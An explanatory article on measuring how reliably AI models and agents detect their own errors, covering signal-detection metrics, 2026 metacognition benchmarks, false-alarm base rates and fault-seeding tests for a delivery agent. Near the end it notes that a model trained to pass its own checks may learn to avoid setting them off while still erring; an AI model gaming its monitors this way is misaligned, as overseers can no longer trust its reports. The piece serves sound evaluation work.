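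Averaged over 40 examples, signals for emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while it thrashed and fell when it recovered. But such signals may also be high at many other times. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic was active during thrashing and also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes. Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of the later model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, so the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Even if the panic feature was active in every case of thrashing, thrashing would account for only about 6% of the episodes in which it was active.

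### How common are such failures?

A single well-documented failure shows that it can happen, but not how often. Remote Agent had run for about 20 hours in flight when people discovered the deadlock, after more than 300 hours of ground tests without one. If ground and flight conditions were equivalent, that is about one deadlock in 320 hours, which would give the six-hour run on Friday about a 2% chance of another. Counting only the flight hours raises the rate to about one in 20 hours and the chance to about 26%. The mission's engineers judged the risk to be very low, and Friday's run was uneventful, but that result is compatible with either estimate.

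People also can't report failures they don't notice. The stopped plan was easy to notice because it left an engine running when it should have been off. Thai characters in an English answer are just as noticeable, but a user who receives a slightly worse answer may have no reason to complain. Anthropic suspects that the lost-token fault also affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it on that model, so nobody knows how many of its answers were affected.

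The 0.01% estimate for thrashing also misses some errors, because it covers only transcripts in which the model's reasoning visibly conflicts with its answer. The triangle problem produced that conflict because the model could still calculate 24. If the model had learned the wrong label for a problem it could not solve, it would probably have written 48 with no visible conflict, and a search for thrashing would not have found the error.

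## How the reliability of a self-monitor is measured

Testers measure a monitor's hit rate by running it on answers they have already marked right or wrong and calculating the share of wrong answers it flags. Failures observed in operation can't give this rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

### What accuracy and calibration leave out

Two models can be equally good at a task but differ in how well they recognise their own mistakes. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three language models classify 20,000 sentences and sentence fragments as positive or negative and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 showed almost the same skill, at a level where an unbiased judge would be right about 95% of the time. But Mistral's confidence ratings were better at distinguishing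 its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.80 for DeepSeek.

Calibration doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A well-calibrated model can be unable to flag its errors. Servajean and Servajean describe the reverse case, a model that is 100% confident whenever it is right and 99% confident whenever it is wrong. This model is far too confident in its mistakes, but a threshold between 99% and 100% would catch all of them.

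### d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio

AUROC measures this ability directly, but the score also depends on how good the model is at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate the ability from task performance. In this theory, the answer to the task is a type-1 judgment and the confidence in that answer is a type-2 judgment.

The theory assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence, x, that the text is positive. Across all negative texts, x follows a bell curve. Across all positive texts, it follows another bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. The model answers "positive" whenever x is above a fixed criterion. Its skill, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

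d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of positive texts that the model calls positive, F is the share of negative texts that it calls positive, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If a model calls 95% of positive texts and 5% of negative texts positive, d′ is z(0.95) − z(0.05) = 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far x lies from the criterion. When d′ is large, most right answers come from evidence far from the criterion, and the few wrong ones come from evidence just on the wrong side of it, so confidence separates the two very well. When d′ is small, both right and wrong answers often come from evidence near the criterion, so even an ideal observer's confidence can't separate them cleanly.

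Meta-d′ uses this relationship in reverse. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. The M-ratio compares it with the model's real skill:

M-ratio = meta-d′/d′.

The M-ratio is meta-d′, which measures how informative a model's confidence ratings are about its accuracy, divided by d′, which measures how accurate its answers are. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a higher ratio is possible if a model gathers more evidence after answering. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.90. DeepSeek had a d′ of 3.24 and a meta-d′ of 2.25, so its M-ratio was 0.69. Its answers were as accurate as those of a judge who is right about 95% of the time, but its confidence ratings were only as informative as those of an ideal observer who is right about 87% of the time. The 0.69 doesn't mean that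 DeepSeek caught 69% of its errors.

### When AUROC and M-ratio disagree

Servajean and Servajean also asked the models whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. GPT-5's M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 on the three tasks, with no significant differences. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, mostly because it did some tasks better than others. Someone looking only at AUROC would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 monitors itself much better on some tasks than on others.

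The two measures can therefore put models in opposite orders:

| Model and task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the first two rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC and Mistral has the higher M-ratio. Both differences are statistically significant, but the rows differ in task as well as model. The last two rows use the same task, and the two measures again rank them in opposite orders, but the difference in M-ratio could be due to chance and the difference in AUROC is too small to matter.

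Which measure to use depends on the decision. A delivery company that wants to know which plans a person should check needs the AUROC, or preferably the hit rate and false-alarm rate at its own threshold. A high M-ratio is not enough for this purpose, because a monitor can make perfect use of poor evidence and still miss errors. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model has information about its errors that its confidence ratings do not reflect.

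### Where language models strain the theory

Signal detection theory needs graded confidence ratings, but language models use few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those, and no confidence threshold can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones.

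The choice of confidence scale affects the measured M-ratio. With a scale from 0 to 20, GPT-5.2's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89, although accuracy stayed about the same. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, models kept reporting values near the top. Apparent differences in self-monitoring may therefore partly reflect a habit of writing certain numbers.

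Meta-d′ also assumes a task with two possible answers, which causes more trouble because most questions that people put to language models aren't like that. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally computed M-ratios for trivia questions with free-form answers, then dropped them. Without a two-way choice to supply d′, the calculation has to take both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio then stays near 1 by construction, and departures from 1 mostly reflect unequal widths of the two bell curves. The same objection applies to Dai and Wang's M-ratios, because they computed d′ from confidence. Those M-ratios rank the six models in the same order as AUROC does, so they add little to it.

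There are simpler alternatives for open questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks the model a yes-or-no question about its own answer and compares how often it says yes after right and wrong answers. Cacioli measures how much the confidence signal reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

I(correct; confidence)/H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, and I is the amount by which knowing the model's confidence reduces that entropy. Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratio I/H(correct) ranged from 15% to 30% on trivia questions.

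Cacioli's study also shows how faulty marking can distort a measurement of monitoring. Its first two versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. The program that marked the answers often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. With better marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and was zero on a second. Even the −0.80 is unconvincing with only four models, and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship.

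### Keep or withdraw

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, avoids numerical confidence by asking for a decision. The battery has 524 items in six areas, including learning made-up words, understanding other people's beliefs and comparing numbers. In five of the areas, each of 20 models first chose an answer, then said whether it would keep or withdraw it and whether it would bet on it. The main score is the withdraw delta:

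P(withdraw, given a wrong answer) − P(withdraw, given a right answer).

One measure of a self-monitor's reliability is its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags 75% of bad delivery plans and 10% of sound ones scores 65 percentage points. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

Five models, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on most tasks. Eight models withdrew wrong answers considerably more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39.4 points. On six items designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, yet kept and bet on them all.

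Some of these scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 points on the task that included comparing numbers, but it was right on 97.7% of the 88 items, so it gave only two wrong answers. It would get this score by withdrawing both of them and 6 of the 86 right ones. If the five tasks count equally, leaving this one out lowers the model's average from 39.4 to about 26 points. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the task, so its withdraw delta is undefined. As models improve, it becomes harder to find questions that can test their monitoring. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a broader battery, tries to avoid problems that are too easy or too hard in its 200 monitoring items.

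Each model also took the battery only once, and a tendency to withdraw may partly be a response to the wording. *MIRROR* (2026) addresses the second problem by measuring behaviour through five independent channels, so that a model can't do well just because one answer format suits it.

The sixth area tests whether models ask for help before answering. A correct direct answer earns full credit, a correct answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But answering directly has the higher expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is above one half. Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task, so rarely asking for hints may have been the best policy.

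### Delegating a question and changing an answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) adapts tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a language model sees how well a teammate answered earlier questions. The model then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team.

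A model could play this game well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore first asked the model all the questions without a teammate, then measured whether it later delegated the ones it had got wrong. The analysis controlled for topic, question length and similar cues and, where token probabilities were available, for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation, which would be 1 if the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong.

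The highest value for any model on four sets of questions was 0.3. For models that return token probabilities, the link between uncertainty in the first test and delegation in the game was stronger, reaching almost 0.5. This suggests that models have some internal sign of uncertainty but make limited use of it. The sign is also imperfect, since models changed nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give in the game. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better team member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets.

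Some failures to delegate had little to do with monitoring. OpenAI's models delegated too few questions, even to a teammate with a perfect record. A developer who saw only the final score could mistake this for an inability to recognise hard questions.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test, is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. Because models change some answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its earlier response was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the game, it has gained 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, or about 0.38. The best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have.

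Choosing at random would also change many answers, so Ackerman checked whether models switched to their second choice from the first test and whether their answers became more random. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. This is evidence of a kind of self-knowledge, but the game doesn't measure error detection, because the experimenter tells the model its answer was wrong.

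### Evaluation and control under social pressure

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tests how 35 models revise their analyses of 130 problems in medicine, software and statistics. Each model first analysed a problem alone, then reviewed its analysis using a checklist, and finally revised it after reading eight analyses by other models and a summary of the majority view. The three steps distinguish changes caused by self-review from changes caused by pressure to agree.

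The title states that larger models are better at evaluation (assessing reasoning) but no better at control (adjusting their own beliefs and strategy). The published scores give this little support. Across four OpenAI models in ascending order, from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.4, evaluation rises from 46 to 61, 66 and 68, and control rises from 62 to 67, 73 and 82. In the Gemma family, the two scores rise and fall together. Other language models assign these scores and may reward fluent writing. One general factor explains 80% of the differences between models across the scores, so the benchmark may barely distinguish the abilities it names.

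Another reason not to read the results as hit rates is that 100 of the problems have no single right answer, and part of the scoring substitutes the majority view of 28 other models for the truth. The checklist raised the share of claims that models revised from 37% to 96%, but revising nearly every claim on request doesn't show that a model can tell which ones are weak.

In the most informative experiment, Abtahi and colleagues took 30 problems with known answers and reversed the figures for how many analysts agreed, but left the analysts' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by only 0.2 points, while that of Mistral Small 3.1 moved by 11.6. Some models evidently followed the numbers more than the arguments. In a system where models check one another, such a model could adopt a mistake the others share and make it unanimous.

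### Better reasoning and better monitoring

Several of these tests suggest that a model can become better at solving problems without becoming better at recognising its errors. The clearest comparison in Cacioli's battery is between two versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version that reasons at length ranked 4th in accuracy but had a withdraw delta of 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the version without extended reasoning, which ranked 12th. Ackerman likewise found that models seemed to do worse at the Delegate Game in thinking mode, partly because they became nearly certain of whatever they answered.

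Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, compared 12 leading models with 460 people and reports that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability. Highly accurate models routinely judged their own wrong answers to be correct. *MetaCtrl* (2026) studies controllers that monitor a reasoning model and determine how it should proceed, and finds that stronger general-purpose models are not necessarily better controllers.

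These results don't show that better reasoning harms monitoring. Cacioli calls the battery's rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta "largely inverted", but also reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two scores, which means they are nearly unrelated. The paper supports the inversion by citing the trivia study, but Cacioli later withdrew that study's similar finding. On the battery's calibration task, the withdraw delta fell as Qwen models got larger, rose as GPT-5.4 models got larger, and stayed flat across Gemma sizes. Ackerman found that newer models generally delegated better than older ones. Developers can't assume that monitoring will improve with accuracy, so they have to test it separately.

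### Few errors and many alarms

A monitor that scores well on a test battery can still raise mostly false alarms in normal use, because errors make up a much larger share of the answers in a battery. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. A monitor with a 90% hit rate flags 180 of these and misses 20. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 right answers. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27%, are real.

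The same monitor looks very different when errors are more or less common:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% | 2 |

The AUROC and M-ratio could be identical in all four rows. A test in which half the answers are wrong would therefore make alarms look much more trustworthy than they are in a system that is usually right. Improving the system also makes each alarm less trustworthy, even if the monitor stays equally good.

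Whether 670 alarms are too many depends on how the flagged answers are used. If a person reviews them, the monitor is very useful, because they contain 180 errors, while 670 answers picked at random would contain only about 13. If a program discards them all, it also loses 490 correct answers. For at least half the alarms to be real at this error rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% or lower.

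Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms usually increases misses. Servajean and Servajean found that models can make a similar adjustment when told about risks. When a prompt warned that one of two answers was risky, GPT-5 required much more evidence before giving that answer. In most of the cases they tested, the models' skill hardly changed. Such instructions can make a model more cautious, but there is no reason to expect them to make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

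### How many failures a test needs

When errors are rare, waiting for them to occur naturally takes a long time. Fault seeding, or planting known errors, gives engineers as many failures as they need, and they know where each one is.

Suppose a monitor catches all of 300 seeded faults. If its true miss rate is m and the faults are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)^300.

A monitor with a miss rate of m = 1% would get a perfect score about 4.9% of the time, so a perfect score rules out miss rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level. It doesn't show that the monitor misses nothing, because a monitor that misses one fault in 200 would still get a perfect score 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses nothing in n trials, we can conclude only that its miss rate is below 3/n at that confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about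 3,000 faults without a miss.

This limit applies only to failures like those seeded. If the 300 faults are split equally among five kinds of breakdown, catching all 60 of one kind supports only the claim that the miss rate for that kind is below about 5%. Three hundred copies of the same wrong address with different street names would be closer to a single test than to 300. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A monitor that flags none of 300 sound plans could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 98 false alarms among 9,800 right answers.

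Seeding can also help estimate how many real errors the monitor missed. Suppose engineers hide 100 faulty plans in a month's work, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 45 plans that contain real errors. If real errors are as likely to be caught as seeded ones, those 45 are 90% of the real errors, so there were about 50 and the monitor missed 5. If real errors are only half as likely to be caught, there were about 100 and it missed 55. Testers can't tell from the seeded faults which of these is true, so they should copy the form of errors from past failures where they can.

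### A test for the delivery agent

A sound test starts with every kind of breakdown, since a high average can hide a complete inability to detect one of them. For the agent that plans a van's round, the faults might be:

| Breakdown | Fault to seed |
|---|---|
| Explicit contradiction | An arrival time that conflicts with a departure time many lines away |
| Loop or stall | A planner that keeps swapping two stops but describes the swap differently each time |
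| Plausible but invalid step | The inference that the ring road is jammed because a parcel is late |
| False premise | The pharmacy's old address, sometimes with a newer record available and sometimes without |
| Faulty monitor | A monitor that reads the noon deadline as midnight |

The testers should report a hit rate for each row and include harmless edits in other plans, such as a changed but equally valid departure time. Otherwise, the monitor might learn to detect edits rather than errors. The case of the old address with no newer record is an extra check, because the agent has no information that would reveal the error. If the monitor flags those plans more often than harmlessly edited ones, the testers have probably left a clue in them.

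The test also needs examples of sound but unusual reasoning, such as a plan that sends the van to its most distant stop first because a bridge closes at ten. If the monitor flags such plans as often as faulty ones, it is detecting novelty rather than errors. A test whose only sound plans are ordinary would miss this problem, and a monitor that stops the agent whenever it tries something original could make the agent worse at its job.

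Next, the testers should give an outside observer, such as another model or a simple classifier, the same input that the agent received and have it predict which plans are faulty. If the observer does as well as the agent's own monitor, there is no evidence that the monitor has privileged access to the agent's reasoning. It may only be counting the stops in each plan, which a simpler program could do.

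To find out whether the alarms improve the agent's work, testers can run the same tasks with the monitor switched off, and then with its alarms replaced by the same number of random ones. If the plans improve as much with random alarms, the benefit comes from retrying, not from detecting errors. Testers can also corrupt the monitor in other ways, such as making it read the wrong deadlines, to see whether any other part of the system detects that its alarms have become worthless or have stopped.

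The testers should also repeat the measurements in a domain not used to build the monitor, such as hospital rosters, without changing the threshold. This checks whether the monitor has learned signs of error that are specific to delivery plans. In Cacioli's battery, GLM-5's withdraw delta was zero on the calibration task and 59.1 points on the social understanding task, so a result from one domain can be badly wrong for another. At least part of such a difference may be noise, so the testers should seed enough faults in each domain.

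Finally, evaluators need to retest a self-monitor after every round of further training, because earlier results describe the model as it was before that training. Even models from the same developer can evidently behave in opposite ways. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers in Cacioli's battery, while DeepSeek-V3.2, run without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the calibration task. If training rewards a model for passing its own checks, the model may learn to avoid setting off the checks while still making errors. Retesting with new faults can expose this, but reusing the old ones may not, since the model could have learned to recognise them.

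### What fault seeding cannot cover

Even a perfect result on all these tests covers only faults that somebody thought of. Faults that arise only when several individually harmless conditions coincide, like the deadlock in Remote Agent, are hard to seed because there are so many combinations of conditions.

Seeding faults also doesn't measure how often each kind occurs in practice. A monitor might catch 99% of contradictions but only 10% of false premises. If false premises cause most of the failures in use, the average detection rate over equal numbers of each seeded fault will be far too high. To correct the average, the company needs records of real failures, which are incomplete for the same reason that made seeding necessary.

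The testers also miss some errors. They can seed an old address only if they know the new one. If the pharmacy has moved and the testers still have its old address on file, they will count the faulty plan as sound and record a false alarm if the monitor flags it.
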